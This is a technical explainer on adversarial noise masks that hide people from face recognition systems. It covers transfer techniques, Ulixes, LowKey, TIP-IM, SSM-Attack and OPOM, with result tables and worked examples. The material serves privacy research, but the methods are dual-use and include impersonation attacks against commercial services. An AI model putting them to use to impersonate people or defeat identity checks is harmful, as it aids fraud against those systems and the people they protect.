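Input variation applies a new random transformation T, such as a small rotation or resizing, before each gradient calculation. The user then follows the gradient of D(T(x + δ)) instead of D(x + δ). Noise that works only at one exact position loses its effect when the image is transformed, so the search favours noise that tolerates such changes. This should also help a mask survive the operator's cropping and resizing. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined the method with momentum and an ensemble. The combined attack had an average success rate of 73.0% against the leading defences and official baselines from a 2017 competition, 6.6 percentage points above the winning attack.

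Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, vary the surrogate. Their method, DFANet, uses dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Engineers normally use dropout during training, but DFANet applies it to a trained model while computing the mask, with a new random selection after every convolutional layer in every round. In effect, each round attacks a slightly different version of the one model the user downloaded.

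If the drop rate is too low, the versions are nearly identical, and if it is too high, they can no longer recognise faces and their gradients become useless. Zhong and Deng used 10% for ResNet-50 but only 2.5% for MobileNet, a smaller network designed for phones.

A newer method, Diverse Parameters Augmentation, uses a varied set of surrogates saved at intermediate points of training. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes it as a significant improvement for face recognition. Unlike dropout, which needs only a finished model, the method requires training runs.

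Zhong and Deng tested their techniques on impersonation. They altered 100 photos to match each of 100 photos of other people, with a noise budget of 10/255. An attempt succeeded if the target model accepted the pair as the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people. They ran three experiments, each with four models that differed in only one respect, which was either their training photos, their training loss or their network design. The table shows the average success rate over the 12 combinations of surrogate and target in each experiment.

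| Technique | Different training photos | Different losses | Different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 27.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| With dropout | 63.5% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
| With momentum | 39.1% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| With momentum and dropout | 85.2% | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| With momentum and input variation | 78.7% | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| With all three | 88.3% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Dropout more than doubles the success rate of plain repeated steps but adds only 5 to 10 percentage points when momentum and input variation are already used. Some pairs of models also have below-average success rates. Noise made with MobileNet fooled Inception-ResNet in 4.2% of cases with repeated steps alone and 64.8% with all three techniques.

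Increasing the number of rounds from 13 to 1,500 barely changed the results of plain repetition or momentum alone, but the methods with input variation kept improving. Zhong and Deng also found that the random methods fooled the surrogate less and the targets more, which fits the idea that these methods stop noise from adapting too closely to one model.

They then attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service, using ensembles of three models. With every technique combined, 83.8% to 88.4% of attempts succeeded at a threshold that allows 0.1% false matches, and 56.7% to 73.7% succeeded at the stricter 0.001%. Dropout contributed about 2 to 5 percentage points. A stricter threshold helps users who only want to avoid being recognised, because a masked photo must then be closer to their reference photos to match them.

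### Transfer between different models in Ulixes

Cilloni and colleagues tested Ulixes masks on FaceNet, VGGFace and Facebook's DeepFace. They masked every photo in LFW and measured how much each model's verification accuracy fell. Each model therefore compared two masked photos, rather than a masked holiday photo with an unmasked portrait.

The table gives the reduction in accuracy. Two FaceNet models with different training data share one row, and two VGGFace models with different designs share another, because the published results within each pair are identical. Identical results are surprising for separately trained networks and may be an error.

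| Target | Mask from FaceNet | Masks from VGGFace | Mask from DeepFace | Overlay | Largest change | Combined gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 76% | 7% | 4% | 55% | 44% | 45% |
| VGGFace | 6% | 27–29% | 2% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| DeepFace | 1% | 0–2% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 28% |

These percentages probably measure how much of a system's advantage over guessing was lost. Half of the LFW pairs match, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Cilloni and colleagues report elsewhere that masks reduced FaceNet's accuracy from 99.01% to 61.75%, a loss of 76% of its 49-point advantage. If so, the 6% reduction for VGGFace is only about 3 percentage points.

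Masks made with a single surrogate barely transfer between the three types of model. The last three columns show different ways to combine masks or gradients from several surrogates.

The simplest method, overlay, computes one mask per surrogate and adds the masks together. This can cancel noise in some places and produce too much in others. If three masks change the same pixel value by +3, +2 and −5, the sum is zero and the pixel stays the same. If the changes are +3, +2 and +4, the sum is +9, which is more visible than any of the separate changes. Overlay had the strongest effect in the test, but it raised the average DSSIM to 0.1, compared with about 0.01 for a single mask. A few photos exceeded 0.2, the level that Cilloni and colleagues treat as noticeable, although they report elsewhere in the paper that every photo was below it.

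The second method keeps only the largest change, positive or negative, at each pixel value. In the two examples, this gives −5 and +4. The changes can't cancel or build up, but the one kept may weaken the mask against the other two models. The third method combines the surrogates' gradients in every round, as in the ensemble formula above. Each new gradient reflects the noise added so far, so later steps can correct conflicts between the models. The third method's average DSSIM was 0.05. Cilloni and colleagues prefer the largest-change method because it works almost as well and doesn't have to run all the surrogates together.

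Each ensemble left out the target model but may have included the other model of the same type. This matters most for FaceNet, since a mask from one FaceNet model reduced the other's accuracy by the full 76%. DeepFace provides the cleanest test because there was only one model of its type. The ensemble masks reduced its accuracy by 28% to 30%, nearly as much as a mask computed on DeepFace itself, while masks from other single models reduced it by at most 2%. Some of that gain may come from stronger noise, because at least two of the three ensemble methods changed the photos more than a single-model mask did.

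### Transfer between similar models in LowKey

Cherepanova and colleagues found much better transfer among eight models they trained themselves. Four use ResNet and four use IR, a ResNet variant for face recognition. The models have 50 or 152 layers and were trained with either ArcFace or CosFace, two losses that enforce a margin between different people's embeddings.

LowKey adds its noise to the reference photos. Its accuracy is measured by how often at least one of the 50 reference photos nearest to a test photo shows the right person. With clean photos, this top-50 accuracy was about 97%. When a mask was tested on its surrogate, the model used to make it, accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 0.9%. On the other seven models, masks made with a single surrogate reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 53.0%. The average was 12% when the surrogate and target were both IR or both ResNet models, and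 31% when one was IR and the other ResNet.

The 152-layer models were better surrogates than the 50-layer ones, leaving other models with an average accuracy of 18% rather than 28%. Demontis and colleagues found the opposite, that simpler surrogates worked better, though depth is only one aspect of a model's complexity.

LowKey makes its masks with an ensemble of all four 152-layer models. Across the eight target models, these masks leave recognition rates of 0.6% to 5.5%, but four of those targets are in the ensemble. The table therefore shows only the other four, and compares masks made with the whole ensemble to masks made with each member alone.

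| Mask from | IR-50, ArcFace | IR-50, CosFace | ResNet-50, ArcFace | ResNet-50, CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-152, ArcFace | 9.9% | 18.3% | 41.6% | 46.2% |
| IR-152, CosFace | 2.8% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-152, ArcFace | 16.8% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-152, CosFace | 14.8% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| All four | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

IR-152 with CosFace alone does slightly better than the ensemble against both IR-50 models, but it leaves up to 13.9% on the ResNet-50 models. The ensemble's worst held-out result is 4.2%, so it is safer for a user who doesn't know the operator's model.

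These models are held out in only a limited sense, because the ensemble includes a deeper version of each, trained on the same data with the same loss. Protection was weaker on UMDFaces, another photo collection, where the ensemble left recognition rates of 4.5% to 15.1% on the held-out models. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller database, which contains fewer strangers who could rank ahead of the user.

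### Why the two results differ

All eight LowKey models were trained on the same collection, MS-Celeb-1M, with the same procedure. The Ulixes models differ more, since FaceNet and VGGFace were trained with the triplet loss and DeepFace as a classifier, and their training collections only partly overlap. Zhong and Deng's experiments show that training data alone can greatly affect transfer. With plain repeated steps, noise from a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2 succeeded against one trained on CASIA-WebFace in 66.0% of cases, while noise from the CASIA-WebFace model succeeded against one trained on MS-Celeb-1M in only 5.0%.

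Image size may also contribute to the poor transfer. LowKey's models all take faces of 112 by 112 pixels, while the Ulixes models require different sizes, and resizing can blur or weaken the noise. Cilloni and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it separately.

LowKey's noise is also visible. It changes the texture of the skin and adds spots, and the method sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel value can change. When Cherepanova and colleagues increased the LPIPS penalty from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the noise less visible, the held-out models' accuracy on images protected using the ensemble rose from 2.4%–4.2% to 18.0%–24.3%.

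The tests also measure different things. LowKey succeeds if, in a database of more than a million photos, 50 photos of strangers rank above every photo of the user. Ulixes has to change whether two photos count as a match at a given threshold. Neither result therefore gives the protection rate a user should expect against an unfamiliar system.

### Newer models and commercial services

Some recent results show strong transfer between modern face models. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) used ArcFace to alter photos so that face-swapping software couldn't extract the person's identity. The cosine similarity between the clean and altered photos' embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical, fell on average by about 0.98 on CosFace and SphereFace and by 0.99 on ElasticFace, so almost none of the original match remained. But all four models use related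 margin-based losses, and the paper did not compare the altered photos with other photos of the same person.

Vision transformers may be harder to fool than convolutional networks (CNNs). They divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, whereas CNNs build up features from small filters. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested face-paint patterns on seven CNNs and three transformers. The best pattern was optimised on a transformer. When an image generator added it to photos, accuracy was 4% to 37% for the CNNs and 44% to 50% for the transformers. When 20 people wore it as real paint, accuracy was 91% to 94% for the transformers, but two of the CNNs scored higher, at 95% and 97%. Face paint is far more visible than a noise mask and changes the photo in a different way, so these figures are only indirect evidence about noise masks.

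Studies of ordinary image classifiers, not face recognition systems, show that better techniques can help noise computed on transformers fool CNNs. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), noise computed on a transformer with momentum alone fooled six CNNs in 50.9% of cases on average. Changing how the transformer processes the image during the attack raised this to 84.3%. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), noise computed on an ensemble of transformers fooled CNNs about 88% of the time, though it still worked better on other transformers.

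A target's own weaknesses can matter more than its resemblance to the surrogate. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) optimised a physical patch using ArcFace as the surrogate and tested it on ten people. The patch defeated ArcFace in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. But single-step noise rarely fooled FaceNet in the earlier verification test.

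Transfer also depends on the person in the photo. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found lower transfer rates for difficult faces and attributes them to differences in how two models arrange the embeddings around those faces. The paper also notes that more than 75% of the faces in a common training collection are Caucasian, compared with less than 25% in the FairFace test collection. A mask's average protection rate could therefore overstate how well it protects people who are poorly represented in the training data.

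Averages over models have a similar problem. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) examined 60 detectors of manipulated faces and found that overall transfer rates hid large differences between combinations of surrogate and target. Averages from different studies are even harder to compare because the models, photos and preparation steps vary, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*.

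In tests on commercial services, researchers don't choose the target model themselves. In 2020, Zhong and Deng altered 4,069 LFW photos and submitted the standard LFW pairs to Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. The services' accuracy fell from 97–99% to 69–74%, where guessing gives 50%. The services may have replaced their models since then. *Flux-Guard* (2026) tested newer versions of Face++ and Aliyun, but it alters faces with an image generator instead of adding noise. It also reports the average confidence that the photo shows a chosen stranger, rather than a protection rate.

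The most recent test of protective masks is less encouraging. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) evaluated masks on commercial services and on open models that weren't used to compute the masks. A mask designed around the operator's cropping and alignment steps reached 98.2% protection on FFHQ, a collection of portraits. On Amazon Rekognition, protection reached 74% at best. The commercial tests used only 99 to 300 samples each, and no pair of different people received a Rekognition score above 10 out of 100. The threshold intended to give 1% false matches could therefore lie anywhere in a range of scores, and the protection rate depends on which score the operator chooses.

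## Making a separate noise mask for each photo

A user can compute a new upload mask for every photo, fitting the noise to that photo's pixels. Ulixes, the method by Cilloni and colleagues, does this with the triplet loss used to train FaceNet, and takes a few seconds per photo on a laptop. It accounts for the possibility that the operator already has clean, named photos that the user can't alter.

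### Reversing the triplet loss

Training lowers the triplet loss by moving an anchor photo a towards a positive p, which shows the same person, and away from a negative n. Ulixes swaps the positive and the negative. If L is the original loss and d(u, v) is the distance ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ between two embeddings, the reversed loss is

L_adv(a, p, n) = L(a, n, p) = max(d(a, n) − d(a, p) + m, 0).

Here the anchor is the photo with its current mask, the positive is the clean version of the same photo, and the negative is a target face, usually another person's. Lowering L_adv moves the masked photo towards the target face and away from its clean version. The loss reaches zero once the masked photo is closer to the target face than to the clean version by at least the margin m.

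Each round computes the gradient of L_adv with respect to the pixels, rescales it and subtracts it from the noise δ:

δ ← δ − 0.01 · ∇L_adv / ‖∇L_adv‖∞.

The norm ‖ ‖∞ is the size of the largest gradient entry. The pixel value with the strongest effect therefore changes by 0.01, and the others change in proportion to their gradient entries. The sign-based methods described earlier change every value by the full step. Ulixes stores colours on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is 0.5% of the range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255.

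Cilloni and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula where there should be a minus sign. They describe a loop that runs until the loss, L_adv, reaches zero, but adding the gradient would raise the loss and move the masked photo back towards its clean version.

### One update with small numbers

In the earlier two-number example, the clean holiday photo had the embedding (0.2, 0.3) and a stranger's photo had (1.4, −0.6). Suppose the stranger is the target face, the margin is 0.5, and earlier rounds have moved the holiday photo to (0.6, 0.0). The masked photo is then 0.5 from its clean version and 1.0 from the stranger, so

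L_adv = 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

The distance to the stranger grows fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), and the distance to the clean version in the direction (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−1.6, 1.2), the rates at which the loss changes with each number of the embedding.

Suppose the photo had only three pixel values, and raising each by one unit shifted the embedding by (2, −1.5), (−1, 0.75) and (0.75, 1). The gradient entry for the first is 2 × (−1.6) + (−1.5) × 1.2 = −5.0. The other two entries are 2.5 and 0. Dividing all three entries by 5.0 and multiplying by 0.01 gives −0.01, 0.005 and 0. Subtracting these from the pixel values raises the first by 0.01, lowers the second by 0.005 and leaves the third unchanged.

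These changes move the embedding to about (0.625, −0.019). It is now 0.53 from the clean photo's embedding and 0.97 from the stranger's, and the loss is 0.94. At this pace, 15 more rounds would move the embedding to (1.0, −0.3), where it is 1.0 from the clean photo's embedding and 0.5 from the stranger's, and the loss is zero.

### When the loop stops

The loss can't reach zero until the masked photo is at least the margin m from its clean version. By the triangle inequality, this is possible only if the target face is also at least m from the clean photo. The stranger in the example is 1.5 away, so with a margin of 1.6 the loss could never fall below 0.1 and the loop would run forever.

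Cilloni and colleagues tried margins from 0.2 to 2.0, although the largest distances they saw between embeddings were around 1.8. Ulixes therefore also stops when a round changes the distance from the clean version by no more than 0.01. The round in the example changed that distance by 0.03, so the loop would continue.

The cap on DSSIM limits how visible the mask can be. Cilloni and colleagues set the threshold for a noticeable change at 0.2, but they don't base it on a survey of viewers. Their single-model masks stayed far below it, with occasional values of 0.05. When the target was the farthest face, the average change was about 1.5 levels out of 255 per colour value.

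*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) compared several measures of noise with survey responses and found that perceptibility did not rise in proportion to any of them, including the total length of the noise.

### Choosing a target face

Cilloni and colleagues compared five ways to choose the target face, using 10 photos of each of 25 people. These photos form 1,125 pairs of the same person and 30,000 pairs of different people. The table gives the share of each kind of pair that FaceNet accepted as a match. The ranges cover the different margins.

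| Target face | Same person, accepted | Different people, accepted | Average DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 91% | 6% | 0 |
| Farthest face | about 40% | 8–11% | 0.010 |
| Five random faces in turn | 21–37% | 7–9% | 0.016 |
| Farthest face, then five random ones | 37–52% | 8–9.5% | 0.016 |
| Most similar face beyond the margin | 8–87% | 7–11% | 0.007 |
| No target face | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.010 |

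The farthest face is a poor target because both photos in each pair carried masks. Photos of one person have similar embeddings, so the same face is probably the farthest from most of them, and the masks push them all toward the same place. Suppose a user's two photos are 0.6 apart, at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9). Moving each two-thirds of the way to the stranger at (1.4, −0.6) puts them at (1.0, −0.3) and (1.0, −0.1), only 0.2 apart. Each is at least 1.0 from its clean version, but the masked photos match each other better than the clean ones did. An operator who learns the name behind one masked photo can name the other.

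Larger margins made this worse because they push the photos closer to the shared target. Random faces work better because they push a person's photos in different directions. Starting with the farthest face and then using random ones loses some of that benefit.

Using the most similar face as the target gives the widest range of results. Ulixes picks the nearest face that is farther away than the margin, so with a margin of 0.2 it can stop after a very small shift, and FaceNet still accepted 87% of the matching pairs. The results are good at the largest margins because few photos have any other face at least 1.8 away. When there is none, Ulixes uses the photo itself as the target, which is the same as having no target face.

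Without a target face, the masks scattered each person's photos most widely, and correct verification fell from 0.91 to 0.084. If two photos start with the same embedding and each moves by 1.0, they stay together when they move in the same direction but end up √2, or about 1.41, apart when they move at right angles. Cilloni and colleagues suggest that this approach can also move photos into parts of the embedding space where no real face lies. That would explain why fewer pairs of different people matched than before masking, whereas a target face tends to bring different people's photos together.

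These figures measure how well masked photos match one another. They don't cover comparing a masked holiday photo with a clean portrait, where aiming the mask at the farthest face may work well enough.

### A mismatch in the published formulas

For the version without a target face, Ulixes uses the clean photo x as the positive and an almost identical copy, x + c, as the negative. The constant c raises each pixel value by 0.00001, far too little to show. Cilloni and colleagues give the resulting loss in their Equation 6 as

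d(x + δ, x) − d(x, x + c) + m.

But substituting these photos into the triplet loss (their Equation 1) and its reversed form (their Equation 3) gives

max(d(x + δ, x + c) − d(x + δ, x) + m, 0).

The distance between the masked photo and its clean version has opposite signs in the two formulas. The other distance in Equation 6 is between the clean photo and its copy, so it doesn't depend on the mask or affect the gradient. Equation 6 also lacks the cut-off at zero.

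The two formulas produce different masks. Adding the gradient of Equation 6, as the printed plus sign in the update indicates, moves the photo directly away from its clean version. Subtracting it would pull the photo back. In the formula derived from Equations 1 and 3, the two distances are nearly equal, so their gradients almost cancel. Rescaling the small remainder to 0.01 makes it a full step, which moves the embedding roughly at right angles to the line back to the clean photo. This fits Cilloni and colleagues' description of a "seemingly random direction" that always leads away from the original.

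Neither loss can reach zero in practice, because Equation 6 grows as the photo moves away and the derived version stays close to m. The 0.01 movement rule or the DSSIM cap must therefore end the loop. Both versions avoid pulling the photo towards another person, so the reasoning about scattered photos applies to either, but anyone reproducing the results would have to work out which version the experiments used.

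### Verification, identification and clustering on FaceNet

Cilloni and colleagues then tested the version without a target face on larger collections. They computed and tested these masks on the same FaceNet model, so the results are white-box and don't depend on the masks transferring to another model.

The fall in verification accuracy from 99.01% to 61.75% comes from a test on LFW's 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people.

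The identification test is closer to the holiday photo example. The operator had 2, 5 or 15 clean, named photos of each person and tried to name the people in masked photos with seven methods, ranging from a nearest-neighbour search to a small neural network. With only two people in the database, accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it fell sharply as the number of people grew towards 30. A mask with no target face can leave a photo closer to the user's clean photos than to one stranger's, but each additional stranger is another chance for a wrong match. The billions of faces in a search service should therefore help the user, provided the mask transfers to the service's model.

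For the clustering test, Cilloni and colleagues took 30 photos of each of 30 people and used a program that repeatedly merged the closest groups of photos. One version stopped when the remaining groups were more than 1.242 apart, and the other stopped when 30 groups were left. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs on two collections of celebrity photos. Each cell lists the result for the distance cutoff first.

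| Photos masked | PubFig83 | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% / 98.6% | 99.5% / 99.9% |
| 10% | 88.5% / 85.9% | 90.8% / 87.2% |
| 50% | 56.8% / 48.8% | 62.1% / 51.2% |
| All | 26.1% / 23.1% | 29.0% / 26.2% |

Masking 10% of the photos lowered accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, about what one would expect if the masked photos were grouped incorrectly and the clean ones correctly. A user who masks only new photos can therefore expect little protection for the old ones.

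The accuracy measure can make the program's grouping look better than it is. It labels each group with its most common person and counts the share of photos that fit the label, ignoring groups of one. A group of two photos of different people therefore scores 50%, even though the photos don't belong together. Random grouping would score higher than one in 30 for the same reason, so an accuracy of 23% to 26% may be less useful to the operator than it seems. But the measure also leaves out masked photos that end up in groups by themselves, which are successes for the user.

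### Face++ and the comparison with Fawkes and Face-Off

The test on the commercial service Face++ involved both transfer between models and clean reference photos. Cilloni and colleagues uploaded 11,000 named photos of 3,000 people and asked Face++ to identify 3,000 masked photos. They used the largest-change method to combine masks from FaceNet, VGGFace and DeepFace. Face++ correctly identified 96% of clean photos, 45% of photos with Ulixes masks, 90% with Fawkes and 65% with Face-Off. The protection rate, the share of photos not correctly identified, was 55% for Ulixes, 10% for Fawkes and 35% for Face-Off, against a baseline of 4%.

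The Face++ test puts Fawkes at a disadvantage because Fawkes is a poisoning scheme, meant to make later clean photos fail to match. The test added noise only to the queries and left the named photos clean, so Fawkes could not poison anything. Its noise could help only by moving each query far enough to prevent a match, and Cilloni and colleagues ran it with a tight limit on visible change. The 90% accuracy means that Fawkes makes a poor upload mask, but it is weak evidence about how well Fawkes works as poisoning.

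Face-Off is a fairer competitor, since it too masks the photo that the user uploads. Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Face-Off*, measure the average distance from the masked photo to a set of photos of one person. The mask can either increase this distance for the user's own photos or reduce it for a chosen target person. Another version of the loss, called the hinge loss, is meant to stop only when the photo is closer to the target person than to anyone else by a margin. (The printed formula subtracts the largest distance to another person, but that goal requires the smallest.)

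Face-Off then multiplies the finished noise by an amplification factor. With a factor of 5, a change of +2 at a pixel value becomes +10. The user doesn't have to repeat the computation to make the mask stronger, but the noise becomes more visible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested 30 pairings of six celebrities, one as the user and one as the target, and counted how often a service still listed the right person among its first three answers. One set of masks gave these results:

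| Amplification | Face++ | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 3.4 | 78% | 34% | 75% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |

Cilloni and colleagues used a factor of 5.1 in their comparison and found the noise very noticeable. Some users may accept that, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues found in surveys of 423 people that those who cared more about privacy tolerated stronger noise. Ulixes had the advantage of three surrogates in the Face++ test, so its lead over Face-Off doesn't show which loss is better.

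### Steering towards a set of other people

*Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes TIP-IM (targeted identity-protection iterative method), which always uses target identities. The user chooses a set of other identities, and TIP-IM tries to make the operator's system name any one of them. This is easier than imitating one particular person. The set can consist of artificial faces or people who have agreed to take part, which avoids directing a search at an uninvolved stranger. When Ulixes uses no target face, the user can't control whom the system names.

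If s is a photo of one of the chosen identities, TIP-IM reduces

‖f(x + δ) − f(s)‖² − ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

within a noise budget. This resembles the reversed triplet loss, but it uses squared distances and has no margin or cut-off. Squaring simplifies the direction of the attack. The terms that contain the square of f(x + δ) cancel, so the loss always falls fastest along a line parallel to the one from f(x) to f(s), wherever the masked photo is. The loss doesn't reach a natural stopping point, so the budget and the number of rounds limit the mask.

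TIP-IM uses momentum to improve transfer and adds a penalty to keep the masked photos looking natural. The penalty, called maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the average features of a batch of masked photos and those of a batch of real ones. A user with a single photo can fill the batch with transformed copies of it. Yang and colleagues added the penalty because noise limited to 12 or 16 levels out of 255 could still leave visible artefacts.

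The TIP-IM paper's abstract reports a protection rate above 95% against a range of face models, but its introduction gives that figure for white-box tests. Independent results on unknown models are much lower. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, TIP-IM with a noise budget of 12/255 protected 42.9% of photos when the test detected, aligned and cropped each face as real systems do, but only 17.8% when the test shrank the whole photo to the model's input size. TIP-IM computes its noise on an aligned face, so the second, unrealistic test put it at a disadvantage.

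### The strongest recent noise masks

For most other masks, the unrealistic test is easier. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* examined 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026 and found none after 2021 whose available evaluation code aligned faces. The table compares an ordinary momentum attack with SSM-Attack, a 2026 method by the same research team. SSM-Attack first uses a neural network to set how much noise each part of the photo may receive, then searches for noise within those limits. The masks had to stop a model from matching a photo to its clean version, at a threshold that allows about 1% false matches. No model in the table was a surrogate for the masks it was tested on.

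| Mask | Four older models, whole photo | Four older models, aligned face | Three newer models, whole photo | Three newer models, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Momentum, computed through alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| SSM-Attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| SSM-Attack, computed through alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

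Aligning a face changes where the software samples the photo, and in this test it made faces 1.28 times as large as they were when the whole photo was shrunk. Fine noise is very sensitive to such changes. Shifting the sampling positions by half a pixel of the shrunken image cut the momentum attack's protection by as much as 55.5 percentage points on one model, but never cut SSM-Attack's by more than 3.5 points. Cropping away the background had much less effect.

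A further experiment separated two reasons for SSM-Attack's advantage, which are that it puts more noise on the face and that it uses mostly coarse noise, which varies more slowly from pixel to pixel. Concentrating the noise on the face, without changing the average amount, raised protection after alignment from 38.4% to 86.0%, although it also doubled the size of the strongest changes. When the noise covered the whole photo evenly, a half-pixel shift lowered protection by 31.2 points with finer noise but only 0.4 points with coarser noise.

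To compute the mask "through alignment", the user's software follows the gradient back through the operator's likely alignment step. It estimates the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, varies them slightly in each round because another detector may place them differently, and applies the resulting alignment in about half of the rounds. LowKey had already used this idea in 2021. On the newer models, computing the mask this way raised SSM-Attack's protection from 35.1% to 83.9%. On Face++, the gains for the two kinds of mask were 27.3 and 43.4 percentage points. Ulixes crops and resizes faces but doesn't align them in its FaceNet tests, so those results may overstate its protection against systems that align faces.

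In real searches, the operator usually has other photos of the user, not the clean original. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the same team compared masked photos of 142 people with one to nine other photos of each person. After the masked photos were aligned, the version of SSM-Attack without the alignment step avoided every match for 96% of them. This rate is higher than when masked photos were compared with their own originals, probably because two different photos of a person are already less alike.

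Yahn and colleagues designed FaceCloak, another strong candidate, mainly to produce one reusable mask per person, but they also tested a version that computes new noise for every photo. With a nominal budget of 12/255, this version made 82.9% of photos match a chosen other identity, averaged over four models, compared with 46.8% for TIP-IM. Makeup-based methods, which visibly change a face with computer-generated cosmetics, reached at most 75.6% in the same comparison. The ranking is less certain because Yahn and colleagues copied the results for the other methods from an earlier paper. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* found two papers that had tested the same method on the same photos with the same nominal thresholds, and their results for one model differed by 23.7 percentage points.

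## Making one reusable mask for each person

A person-specific mask is noise that the user computes once from a few photos and then adds to every later photo or video frame. It is harder to find than noise for a single photo because it has to work on photos that haven't been taken yet, as well as on face recognition models the user has never seen.

Noise for one photo can follow that photo's gradient, but a shared mask has to be a compromise between photos. Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel value are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 in three photos of the user. Separate masks would raise the value in the first two photos and lower it in the third. The entries add up to 0.6, so a shared mask raises the value in all three, which slightly helps recognition in the third. In a new photo, the mask may change many more pixels in the wrong direction. The mask can lose even more of its effect when the recognition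 model is new too. If it kept 60% of its effect on new photos and 30% on a new model, and these reductions were independent, it would keep only about 18% when both were new.

A fixed mask also relies on each of its pixels falling on the same part of the face in every photo, which alignment can't ensure when the head is turned.

A universal mask goes further and uses the same noise for everybody. This would be convenient, since people could download the mask without having to compute anything. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had shown that a single noise pattern can mislead an image classifier across a collection of images. In *OPOM*, Zhong and Deng (2022) compared universal masks with masks made for a single person.

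### Describing where a person's photos lie

OPOM stands for "one person one mask". Let x₁ to xₙ be the user's photos, f the surrogate and δ the shared mask. OPOM looks for the mask that maximises

Σᵢ d(f(xᵢ + δ), H),

with every value of δ between −ε and ε. H describes where the user's clean photos lie among the embeddings, and d is the distance from a masked photo's embedding to the nearest point of H. The surrogate's training data probably don't include the user, so this description has to come from the user's own photos.

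The simplest method measures each masked photo's distance from its own clean version. This ignores the user's other photos, so a mask can score well by moving one photo of the user close to another. Zhong and Deng tried three alternatives that use all of the user's photos.

The class centre is the average of the clean embeddings, μ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ). The affine hull contains every point of the form

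h = a₁ f(x₁) + … + aₙ f(xₙ), where a₁ + … + aₙ = 1.

For two photos, the affine hull is the infinite straight line through both embeddings. The convex hull also requires every weight to be zero or more, which leaves only the segment between the two embeddings. For three photos, the convex hull is usually a triangle with an embedding at each corner. Both hulls add to a small set of photos by including the points between their embeddings as plausible embeddings of the same person, perhaps in a pose or light that none of the photos shows.

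Suppose the user makes a mask from the holiday photo, with embedding (0.2, 0.3), and the newspaper picture, with embedding (0.2, 0.9). The class centre is (0.2, 0.6). The affine hull is the vertical line through the two points, and the convex hull is the segment between them. The table shows how far the masked holiday photo would be from the centre and each hull, depending on where the mask moves its embedding.

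| Masked holiday photo | Own clean version | Class centre | Affine hull | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.6, 0.0) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.5) | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the nearest point of the convex hull is (0.2, 0.5), which has a weight of 2/3 on the holiday photo and 1/3 on the newspaper picture. In the second row, the nearest point on the full line (the affine hull) is (0.2, 0.0). That point has weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so it lies outside the convex hull, where weights can't be negative. The nearest point of the convex hull is therefore the clean holiday photo, at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

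In the third row, the mask would fail the user because the masked photo lands exactly on the newspaper picture, yet its distance of 0.6 from its own clean version makes the mask look useful. In the fourth row, the distance to the affine hull understates the protection. It is zero because the masked photo is still on the line, even though the photo is at least 0.8 from both clean photos.

### Computing the mask

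OPOM starts from random noise, with each value between −8 and 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In each round, it adds the current mask to all the user's photos and computes their embeddings. For each masked photo, it then finds the nearest point hᵢ of the hull. The affine hull has a direct formula for this, while the convex hull requires an optimisation program. With these points fixed for the round, OPOM updates the mask:

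δ ← clip(δ + sign(Σᵢ ∇‖f(xᵢ + δ) − hᵢ‖), −8, 8).

Each round adds up the gradients of all the photos and moves every mask value up or down by one brightness level. Zhong and Deng used 16 rounds, just enough for a value to go from −8 to 8.

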